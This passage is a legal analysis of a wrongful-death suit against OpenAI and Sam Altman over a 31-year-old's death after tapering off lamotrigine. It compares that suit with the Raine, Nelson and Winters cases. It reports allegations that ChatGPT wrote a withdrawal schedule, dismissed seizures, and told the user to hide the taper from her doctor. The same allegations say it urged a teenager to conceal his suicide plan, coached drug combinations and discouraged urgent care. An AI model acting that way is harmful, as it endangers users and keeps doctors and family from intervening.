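The timing of Assembly Bill 316 favours the Wan family more than it does some of the other plaintiffs. California courts usually presume that a new law doesn't change the legal consequences of past conduct. Adam Raine died in April 2025, before the law took effect, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't apply to his parents' case. Wan's taper began 15 days after the law took effect. OpenAI had made its main design decisions before then, but it was still offering GPT-4o in January 2026, and ChatGPT wrote the replies at the centre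 of the case that month and the next.

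## Why Sam Altman is sued personally

Wan's parents are suing both OpenAI and Altman personally. People at OpenAI decided when to launch GPT-4o, what safeguards to give it and how long to keep it. The law normally treats such decisions as the company's own, so the company pays for the harm they cause. A chief executive isn't liable for a company's wrongs merely because he holds the post, so the parents need proof of something Altman himself did or failed to do.

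### When an executive is personally liable

California's leading case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a burglary at her home in a Los Angeles condominium complex, Frances T. asked for better outdoor lighting. Nothing happened, so she installed her own lights. The board ordered her to remove them. She switched them off, but because of the wiring, this also turned off her existing outdoor lights. That night an intruder raped and robbed her. She sued the association and its directors, and the California Supreme Court allowed her negligence claims against both to go ahead.

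Under the court's test, a plaintiff must show either that a director specifically authorised, directed or took part in the harmful conduct, or that he knew or should have known that something under his control could injure her and carelessly failed to act. Either way, she must also prove that an ordinarily prudent person who knew what he knew would have acted differently. Courts apply the same principle to officers such as a chief executive.

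The test makes officers easier to hold liable for physical injuries than for financial losses. In *United States Liability Insurance v. Haidinger-Hayes* (1970), the same court had refused to hold a company president liable for carelessness that cost an insurer money. Approving a wrong can also count as taking part in it. In *PMC v. Kadisha* (2000), an appeal court held that officers and directors can be liable for a company's wrongs if they knowingly consented to them.

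A different rule lets courts disregard a company's separate existence and treat its debts as its owner's. This usually requires proof that the owner and the company were never really separate, and that treating them as separate would be unjust. The rule would be hard to apply to OpenAI, which has outside investors and a large staff. Altman also told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in the company. Nobody has reported that the Wan family is making this argument, and they don't need it if they can prove that Altman took part in the wrong himself.

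### What plaintiffs say Altman did

Published accounts of the Wan complaint don't describe any specific act by Altman. Colliander reports that the parents are suing him personally, and EconoTimes lists him as a defendant alongside the OpenAI companies, but neither article specifies which of the eight claims are against him. The reported allegation that OpenAI put engagement and user growth ahead of safeguards isn't specific to him.

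Plaintiffs in other cases have been more specific:

- Scott Winters' lawyers at Tech Justice Law allege that Altman "directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment" of GPT-4o, and that in 2024 he deliberately bypassed safety protocols to launch it sooner.
- The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her, alleges that Altman "personally overrode safety objections", according to Fortune (2025).
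- Florida's attorney general alleges in the state's *Complaint* that Altman "has personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit".

Altman is also a defendant in the Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker, and in the Nelson overdose suit, as PPC Land reports. Plaintiffs in cases over GPT-4o now routinely sue him, which may be part of why the Wan family did.

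Most of the specific allegations concern the 2024 launch, and some don't seem to fit even the cases they appear in. Winters' lawyers accuse unidentified OpenAI employees of neglecting suicide-prevention safeguards, but his case is about medical advice and a blood clot. They also allege a "fatal injury" in California, although he lives in Florida and survived. The lawyers may have reused wording from earlier suicide cases. If Wan's parents borrowed these allegations about Altman, they would still have to explain what he did about medical advice.

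Some of the allegations are about Altman's character. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, accusing him of "creating chaos". It also alleges that OpenAI's board fired him over safety concerns and reinstated him five days later. OpenAI disputes that explanation. In March 2024 it published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, had led to the firing. Florida quotes a board member who told the New Yorker that Altman was "unconstrained by truth".

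Section 1101 of California's Evidence Code generally bars using evidence of a person's character to prove how he behaved on a particular occasion. Even proof that Altman misled his colleagues wouldn't show what he knew about GPT-4o and prescription drugs.

### The link from his decisions to Wan's taper

Negligence is the most promising claim against Altman, but the parents have more to prove than the plaintiff in *Frances T.* did. In that case, condominium directors made a decision about one resident's lights, and she was attacked that night. Wan began her taper 20 months after GPT-4o launched, and many other people had worked on the model by then.

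The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 gives the parents a more direct argument against Altman. He personally told users that OpenAI would bring the model back for paying subscribers. In April he had written that recent updates had made it too "sycophant-y and annoying". The parents can therefore argue that he knew the model tended to flatter people and still helped decide to restore it, five months before Wan relied on it.

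The family would also have to show that Wan would have been safer without GPT-4o. She would probably have used GPT-5 instead, so the family's experts would need to test whether that model would have given her the same withdrawal schedule. Altman could reply that OpenAI had withdrawn the worst update long before August, and that he could know a chatbot flatters people without knowing it would manage their withdrawal from a seizure drug. An email or test report warning him about advice on prescription drugs would undercut that defense, but nobody has reported one.

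An interview Altman gave to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in September 2025 may help the parents somewhat. Carlson asked who decided on the moral rules that ChatGPT follows. Altman answered that people should hold him accountable for those decisions and that he could overrule them. His answer is good evidence of his authority over the Model Spec, which includes the rule on medical advice. It doesn't show that he used that authority, or that he ever considered how well GPT-4o followed the rule.

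A court has already rejected a similar attempt to hold a chief executive personally liable based on his authority. In November 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who is handling the federal social media cases, dismissed claims that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was personally liable for concealing the risks Meta's platforms posed to young users. She held that his control over the company wasn't enough without more detail about his own role. Her ruling doesn't bind a California state judge, and it concerned concealment rather than careless design. But Altman's lawyers will almost certainly cite it, and the parents need specific allegations to distinguish their case.

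### Product liability and medical practice

Strict product liability is harder to apply to an executive. It covers businesses that make or sell a product, partly because they can spread the cost of injuries across all their customers, which Altman can't do as an individual. Strict liability also doesn't require proof of carelessness, whereas an officer's personal liability depends on his own wrongdoing. A judge could reasonably decide that strict liability doesn't apply to an officer.

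The parents' best authority may be *Bay Summit v. Shell Oil* (1996), a case about leaking plastic pipes. Shell had supplied and promoted the resin for the pipes but hadn't made the plumbing systems. The appeal court held that a defendant outside the ordinary chain of sale could be strictly liable if it benefited directly from the sale of the product, played a necessary role in bringing it to market, and had substantial influence over how others made or distributed it.

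Altman could plausibly meet the second and third requirements. It is less clear whether he benefited directly if he still owns no shares, though Florida alleges that he "personally and directly benefited" from his decisions. The larger problem is that the court had businesses in mind. Extending the test to a salaried executive would be a significant step and could expose senior managers at many ordinary manufacturers to liability.

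The negligence version of the failure-to-warn claim fits Altman better. The parents could argue that he promoted ChatGPT's expertise while knowing its answers could be dangerous. Florida quotes his description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". But Wan used a different model, and there are no reports that she saw the remark. Evidence that he helped decide what warnings GPT-4o's users received would help the parents more.

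The claim about practising medicine is weaker still. Section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code also applies to anyone who aids or conspires in unlicensed practice, so Altman could violate it without advising Wan himself. But aiding normally requires knowing about the unlawful act and intending to help it happen. Altman surely knew that many people asked ChatGPT about their health, but he could say he thought they were getting lawful information, and that would be hard to disprove.

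The parents could try to use a doctrine that holds senior officers responsible for certain public-safety violations they had the power to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a Baltimore food warehouse. A California appeal court relied on the same doctrine in *People v. Roscoe* (2008), a civil case about a leaking underground fuel tank. Both cases involved detailed safety rules for a physical hazard. A court would have to decide that medical licensing laws are similar and that a violation of this kind can support a private claim for damages, which seems unlikely.

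ArentFox Schiff notes that Winters, too, is suing Altman personally, and that the complaint includes a claim for unauthorised medical practice. If that claim covers Altman, a judge in that case may decide whether an executive can be held liable under it before the question arises in the Wan case. The psychology claim has the same difficulties and is weaker to begin with.

The wrongful-death claim and any survival claim can succeed against Altman only if one of these other claims against him also succeeds.

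### Why lawyers might want him in the case

In published documents, plaintiffs' lawyers say they are suing Altman because they consider him responsible. Tech Justice Law describes him in the Winters complaint as the executive "who personally directed the reckless strategy" of rushing GPT-4o to market. The Wan family's lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, hasn't explained the decision in his reported remarks. WPXI quotes him only on how the chatbot presented itself to users. Any tactical reasons for suing Altman personally are therefore inferences.

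Punitive damages may be one reason the parents sued Altman personally. Suing him adds the chance of a separate award against him, which a jury would set partly by looking at his wealth. California doesn't allow insurers to cover punitive damages, so this is the part of the case most likely to cost him money personally. To win punitive damages from OpenAI, the parents need proof that a senior person there acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and they can use proof about Altman whether or not he is a defendant.

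Access to evidence is a better tactical reason. In California, lawyers can require a party, but not an ordinary witness, to answer written questions under oath. They can also demand documents that a party holds personally, such as messages on a private phone, without a subpoena. And they can use a party's past statements against him without the usual hearsay objection. Those statements would include Altman's posts and his interview with Carlson. OpenAI might have trouble excluding them even if Altman weren't a defendant, because as chief executive he presumably had authority to speak for the company.

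Naming Altman may also make it easier to depose him, that is, to question him under oath before trial. In *Liberty Mutual v. Superior Court* (1992), an appeals court protected an insurance company's president from a deposition. It held that lawyers should start with lower-level employees unless the executive has unique or superior knowledge of the facts. That protection is harder to claim when the plaintiffs accuse the executive himself of causing the harm.

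A chief executive can be called to testify without being sued personally. Zuckerberg testified in the Los Angeles social media trial in February 2026, although the jury was deciding only whether the companies were liable. If Altman made the important decisions about GPT-4o, the Wan family could probably obtain his testimony even if he were not a defendant.

The pressure on Altman to settle may be weaker than it looks. OpenAI would probably pay his lawyers, and California generally requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they incur doing their jobs. OpenAI would also be liable for any negligence he committed in his work, so the parents don't need his money to collect compensation. The pressure comes more from the time he would have to spend on the case and the risk that his private messages would become public.

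The timing could add to that pressure. Colliander reports that OpenAI was preparing to go public when the parents sued. Prospective investors would want to know about lawsuits that accuse the chief executive of ignoring safety, and a settlement would remove at least one. Nobody has reported that the timing influenced the family's decision.

Suing Altman attracted attention. WPXI named him in its headline, KIRO 7 mentioned him in its opening sentence, and Colliander's article ran below a photo of Altman. This doesn't prove that the family sought publicity, and reporters would probably have mentioned him even if he hadn't been sued, because he is much better known than the companies' legal names.

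Keeping the case in state court is a much weaker explanation. Companies often try to move injury suits to federal court when the parties come from different states or countries. Federal law generally prevents this if a defendant is from the state where the plaintiff sued, so lawyers sometimes add a local employee to keep a case in state court. Wan's parents didn't need to sue Altman for that, because OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters already makes it a local defendant in California.

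### What courts have decided about Altman

There are no reports of a ruling on Altman's personal liability in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, or of a motion asking the court to remove him. Judge Murphy's February 2026 order on coordination didn't address whether he was a proper defendant.

If Altman filed a demurrer, the judge would consider how specific the family's allegations are and could disregard bare conclusions. An allegation that he rejected a named safeguard after a particular warning would be much harder to dismiss than one that he "directed" ChatGPT's safety policies, which might not be enough by itself. If the judge found the allegations too vague, the parents would probably get a chance to amend them. Altman could later seek judgment without a trial by offering evidence that other people made the relevant decisions.

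Two state governments are also suing Altman. Florida sued him and five OpenAI companies in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. The attorney general alleges that they misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance, and wants Altman held personally responsible for "reckless and willful conduct". The main statute in the case prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A Florida appeal court held in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008) that individuals can be liable under it only if they took a direct part in the improper dealings. Altman's public promotion of ChatGPT fits that rule more easily than a decision about how the software should respond to one user.

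Altman lives in California, so he can't argue that a San Francisco court has no power over him in the Wan family's suit. He could make that argument in Florida's suit. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a woman sued the chief executive of the company behind 7-Eleven over an assault at one of its Florida shops. The Florida Supreme Court held that the state's courts had no power over him because he worked in Texas and had no personal involvement in Florida. The rule has an exception for intentional wrongs such as fraud. In 2024 a New Mexico judge dropped Zuckerberg from that state's child-safety suit against Meta at his request, while the case against the company continued.

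Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in state court in October 2026, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The attorney general alleges that the company broke consumer protection laws by releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. Under the state's main consumer law, a person can be liable for his own misleading statements even when he makes them for an employer. The Texas Supreme Court held this in *Miller v. Keyser* (2002), a case about a home builder's salesman who misstated the size of lots. Texas would therefore have a stronger case against Altman over something he said about ChatGPT than over a product decision he only approved.

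Neither state has to prove that Altman caused Bowen Wan's death, so a win by either wouldn't establish his liability to her parents. The states' investigations could still help the family by uncovering documents about what Altman knew of GPT-4o's medical advice and what he did about it.

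## How the case differs from suits over suicide and other medical advice

Plaintiffs had been suing OpenAI and Altman over deaths for more than a year before Wan's parents did. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first known wrongful-death suit against the company in August 2025, according to Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025). Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. Many later suits also concern suicide or delusions. Two others, involving the student Sam Nelson and the pastor Scott Winters, concern medical advice and are closer to the Wan case.

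### Adam Raine and OpenAI's answer

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, and that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. They allege that it discussed suicide methods with him and offered to draft a note. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find evidence of his plan and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the evidence hidden.

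The Raines' seven claims rest mainly on product liability and negligence, as the Wan family's reported claims do. But the Raines also cite changes in OpenAI's written rules. They allege that ChatGPT originally had to refuse questions about self-harm, and that five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this rule with instructions to keep the conversation going and let users feel heard, without encouraging self-harm. They say OpenAI also removed suicide and self-harm from its list of banned content in February 2025. No report of the Wan suit mentions a similar change in the rules on medicines.

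OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reports that the company blamed the boy's misuse of ChatGPT. According to other news reports at the time, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also said he had broken its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. His parents allege that he easily got past ChatGPT's early refusals.

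The argument about terms may work better against Wan's estate than against the Raines. Section 6710 of California's Family Code lets a minor cancel most contracts, and if the minor has died, the heirs or the estate's representative can cancel them. The Raines could therefore try to cancel their son's agreement with OpenAI. Wan was 31, so her parents have to attack the terms on other grounds.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the coordinated proceeding, which includes the Raine case and had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. No ruling has been reported on whether the company is liable for Adam's death, and a trial may be far off. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims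 multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge in July to expect 50 or more suits, in litigation that could last for years.

The wait could still help Wan's parents. The Raines' lawyers said in Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) that they expected to show that OpenAI's safety team had objected to GPT-4o's release. If the lawyers obtain that evidence, the Wan family may be able to use it too.

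### The seven suits of November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California. Six concerned adults and one concerned a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey, as Ortutay reported in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (2025). Four of the seven people had died by suicide, and the other three were suing over delusions and other psychological harm. One of those three, Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario, says he had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT as an ordinary tool for more than two years before it drew him into a mental health crisis.

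Wan's purpose, rather than her age, sets her case apart. She wanted to speak more fluently in job interviews, and nobody has reported that she wanted to die or had lost touch with reality.

A more recent suicide case could help the Wan family answer one of OpenAI's standard replies, that the problem belonged to a model it has withdrawn. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father is suing. The conversations at the centre of that suit took place in March and April 2026, according to Focal News, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, so OpenAI will find it harder to give the Habibs that reply. Their case may show whether a newer model still encourages a user who is in danger, though it won't show whether newer models give dangerous advice about prescriptions.

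### When suicide breaks the causal link

In the suicide cases, OpenAI can argue that the person's deliberate act was a superseding cause, meaning that it broke the legal link between anything ChatGPT wrote and the death. California courts have accepted this argument in some cases and rejected it in others.

An appeal court set out the main rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a family alleged that the defendants had driven a man to suicide by deliberately threatening and humiliating him. A careless defendant can be liable for a person's suicide if the carelessness caused a mental condition in which he couldn't resist the impulse. If he was distressed but could still understand and control his actions, the suicide breaks the causal link between the carelessness and his death, and the defendant isn't liable. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable in either situation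 if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

The rule can defeat a sympathetic claim. *Corales v. Bennett* (2009) concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a school official threatened to punish him for joining a protest. The federal appeals court for the western states applied California law and ruled for the school's staff because it found no evidence of an uncontrollable impulse.

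The Raines call OpenAI's choices "deliberate", perhaps partly to invoke the rule on intentional wrongs. That could be difficult because *Tate* requires an intention to cause distress, and a company that designs a chatbot to keep people talking may be reckless about their distress without intending it.

*Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968) may help them more. A patient who had already attempted suicide jumped to his death from a hospital window. The California Supreme Court held that those treating a patient they know may harm himself must take reasonable care to prevent it. A defendant with that duty can hardly call the suicide an unexpected later event, since the duty exists to prevent it. Whether OpenAI had that duty is a separate dispute.

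The November plaintiffs also rely on criminal law, with claims that include assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, according to Ortutay. California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company did so deliberately. Wan's parents have an advantage here because the medical licensing law they rely on doesn't require intent to harm.

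Since Wan did not seek death, OpenAI can't use the suicide rule against her parents. But they face a medical dispute that the Raines don't. Nobody needs an expert to explain how Adam Raine died, whereas Wan had a disease that might have killed her even on her full dose. OpenAI has made a somewhat similar argument against the Raines by citing Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. In both cases, jurors would have to decide how far ChatGPT influenced a choice. In the Wan case, they would also have to decide whether that choice had the physical effect her parents allege, so expert evidence matters much more.

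### What a counsellor owes, and what ChatGPT owed

People generally have no legal duty to rescue others, so the suicide plaintiffs must explain why OpenAI had to protect users from themselves. OpenAI's best California precedent is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Pastors at a large Los Angeles church had been counselling Kenneth Nally, 24, and knew he had recently attempted suicide and was still thinking about it. After he died, his parents sued the church and four pastors, claiming they should have referred him to a psychiatrist who could have prevented his death.

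The California Supreme Court ruled for the church, holding that counsellors who aren't licensed therapists have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. It limited the duty in *Meier* to those with custody or medical care of a patient, and worried that a wider duty would discourage people from offering or seeking help. The court noted that the legislature had exempted clergy from the licensing rules for therapists. Two justices would have recognised a limited duty to advise Nally to see a professional, but thought the pastors had met it.

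OpenAI can argue that a chatbot resembles a hospital even less than a pastor does. The Raines can answer that Nally's pastors were accused of doing too little to prevent a suicide, while ChatGPT allegedly assisted one. The pastors had also encouraged Nally to see doctors. A jury that believed ChatGPT advised Adam to hide his plan from his family would be considering something quite different from a failure to refer him to professional help.

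In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company over his songs. A California appeal court ruled against them, partly because the recordings involved no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". ChatGPT interacts with a particular person and adapts its replies to what that person writes, so both the Raines and Wan's parents can argue that the court's reasoning supports them.

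*Nally* should be less of an obstacle in the Wan case because Wan's parents don't need a duty to protect her from herself. They can rely on the ordinary duty not to injure someone through careless actions, which in their account included writing her doses and explaining away her seizures. *Nally* would become a problem if they argued mainly that ChatGPT should have sent her to a doctor. OpenAI could then say that it had no more duty to refer her than the pastors had to refer Nally. So the parents will probably put the bad advice first and treat the missing referral as part of it.

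Their psychology claim is more vulnerable because, if ChatGPT's comforting replies resemble counselling, OpenAI can ask why software should have duties that the court refused to impose on human counsellors. The parents' best response is that the pastors were exempt from the licensing rules and OpenAI isn't.

### Why suicide safeguards would not have helped Wan

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about improving how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and making emergency services easier to reach, Bloomberg Government reported. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let parents link to a teenager's account. Those measures addressed the dangers in the Raine case. Wan was an adult, so parental controls were irrelevant to her, and a system scanning for suicidal language would have found little in her messages.

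A crisis line wouldn't have met her needs either, because its counsellors are trained to help people in emotional distress and couldn't have told her whether to go back to her last dose of lamotrigine. She needed her neurologist, a pharmacist or, during some of the episodes she described, an ambulance. In its post, OpenAI also raised the possibility of letting users choose a contact whom ChatGPT could alert in severe cases. That might have helped Wan, who apparently lived alone, but only if the system recognised seizures as an emergency.

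California's legislators have also focused on suicide. Senate Bill 243, the state's law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, such as referring the user to a crisis service. It doesn't require one for users who stop taking an essential medicine. Wan's parents therefore have to persuade a court to recognise a precaution that no legislator has described.

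One allegation in *Raine* suggests how difficult that precaution could be to build. Although Adam had discussed his chosen method with ChatGPT dozens of times, OpenAI's automated moderation system rated the risk of self-harm in the last photograph he sent at 0%, according to Courthouse News. Software that analyzes a photograph in isolation may classify it as harmless. A message about tomorrow's dose might look even more ordinary, because doctors and pharmacists send similar messages every day.

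### An adult's freedom to ask

Few people would defend a chatbot that gives a teenager instructions for suicide, so the Raines can ask for firm limits without much risk to other users. Besides money, they want safeguards such as age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. Limits on medical advice pose more risk to other users, because adults have good reasons to ask about their medicines and a right to refuse treatment.

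The California Supreme Court defined that right broadly in *Thor v. Superior Court* (1993). A prisoner who had become quadriplegic refused food and medicine, and the prison's doctor asked for permission to feed him through a tube. The court held that a competent adult may refuse treatment even if he will die without it. OpenAI can cite *Thor* to argue that Wan was entitled to stop taking lamotrigine, and that a company shouldn't have to withhold information from her just because she might make a choice her doctor opposed.

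That argument is serious, but the right to refuse treatment depends on knowing the possible consequences. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a woman died of cervical cancer at 30 after declining the smear tests her doctor had offered. The court held that a doctor must tell a patient about the important risks of refusing a recommended test, because otherwise she can't make an informed choice. Wan also declined a test. ChatGPT isn't a doctor, so *Truman* doesn't apply to it directly, but its reasoning helps her parents. They can accept that an adult may decide for herself and argue that ChatGPT left Wan less able to do so by telling her that warning signs were harmless.

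The same distinction would help a judge write an order that let ChatGPT explain the dangers of stopping lamotrigine but barred it from telling a user that her seizures were harmless.

### Sam Nelson's overdose

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died of an overdose. On May 31, 2025, ChatGPT had allegedly advised him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a plant-based supplement, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on May 12, 2026.

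The parents allege that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss drug use with their son, and that an updated model began coaching him in 2024. Bloomberg Law quotes their allegation that GPT-4o "made personalized suggestions based on the experience Sam indicated that he wanted". It also offered to create playlists for him and put emojis in its replies. The parents say ChatGPT had enough warning signs, because it had stored information about his struggles with drugs.

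Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. They also accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence. These claims make the suit legally very similar to the Wan case, and OpenAI's public reply was almost the same in both.

The facts differ in ways that help each family. Nelson was using drugs for pleasure, and a jury may blame him for that more than it blames Wan for wanting to speak well in an interview. OpenAI can also argue that he would have mixed drugs anyway, since he had been asking about combinations for months. But his parents have a simpler medical case, because a toxicologist can usually identify the drugs in an overdose and explain how they stopped someone's breathing. Wan had too little of a drug in her body, and her parents have to prove what effect that had.

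Nelson's parents want the court to order OpenAI to pause its healthcare products. A pause would protect more people than the reported request in the Wan case, but it would also stop adults from using ChatGPT for ordinary health questions. OpenAI could argue that this is much too broad. There are no reports of a ruling on the parents' request.

### Scott Winters' blood clots

Winters, a former pastor from Florida who survived clots in both lungs, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, he says he had serious symptoms for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else. His lawyers allege that it coached him not to go to the hospital and used religious language that deepened his trust. He says he lost his job, his ministry and his home.

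He makes eight claims, including negligence and violations of consumer protection and privacy laws. The privacy claim concerns his religious beliefs, which OpenAI allegedly exploited to keep him using ChatGPT. The Wan complaint also has eight claims, but none is reported to concern privacy. Reportedly, no court has ruled on his claims.

Winters survived, so he can tell a jury what he believed and what he would have done if ChatGPT had told him to go to hospital. Wan's parents have to infer the same things about her from her messages. Winters can also claim compensation for his own pain without relying on the temporary law that lets an estate recover for the pain of someone who has died.

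Winters's main difficulty is that ChatGPT didn't cause his blood clots, so he has to prove that earlier treatment would have spared him some of the harm. ChatGPT didn't cause Wan's illness either, but she was taking medicine for it, and ChatGPT allegedly helped her stop. Her parents can therefore argue that ChatGPT added to the danger she was in, while Winters says that it delayed his treatment for a danger he already faced.

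### The four cases compared

None of the four families is reported to have won or lost on the main issues. The table summarizes each side's position, and the descriptions of what happened are allegations.

| | Raine | Nelson | Winters | Wan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | August 2025 | May 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| User | 16-year-old student | 19-year-old student | Former pastor | 31-year-old engineer |
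| User's aim | Help with schoolwork, and later to end his life | To use drugs for pleasure, and finally to relieve nausea | To understand his symptoms | To speak more fluently in interviews |
| Harm | Suicide | Fatal overdose | Lung clots, which he survived | Death from epilepsy after stopping a medicine |
| Duty claimed | To protect a vulnerable user and not assist self-harm | Not to recommend dangerous mixtures of drugs | Not to misdiagnose him or discourage urgent care | Not to manage withdrawal from a prescribed drug |
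| Main causation dispute | Whether his death was an independent act | Whether he would have mixed the drugs anyway | Whether earlier treatment would have prevented harm | Whether stopping the drug or her existing illness killed her |
| Change sought | Safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users | A pause in OpenAI's health products | Not reported | Stronger limits on medical advice |

### What is new in the Wan case

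Wan had a prescription for lamotrigine and a specialist who knew why she needed it. Her parents can therefore compare ChatGPT's advice with what that specialist would have told her. Nelson's parents can't make that comparison, because no doctor was supervising his drug use. But the prescription also makes the case more like the questions that ChatGPT answers properly every day. OpenAI could reasonably refuse to discuss recreational drug mixtures at all, but not epilepsy medicine.

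Wan's parents have unusual evidence to show the jury, a written taper schedule with a starting date and a series of doses ending at zero, whereas the Raines must show how thousands of conversations over several months affected a teenager's mind. The written schedule also makes the alleged defect easier to define than excessive warmth or flattery.

The alleged advice about doctors goes further than in the other three cases. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT told Wan to hide the changes to her medicine. Adam Raine's parents also say ChatGPT advised him to keep a secret, but from his family. Winters' lawyers say ChatGPT drew him away from his doctors. Wan saw a doctor during the taper, but allegedly followed ChatGPT's advice to hide the taper from the doctor.

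That allegation could matter more than the schedule. OpenAI usually argues in its defence that ChatGPT supports medical care and doesn't replace it. A doctor may still be able to correct a chatbot's bad answer, but not if the chatbot helps the patient keep the doctor uninformed.
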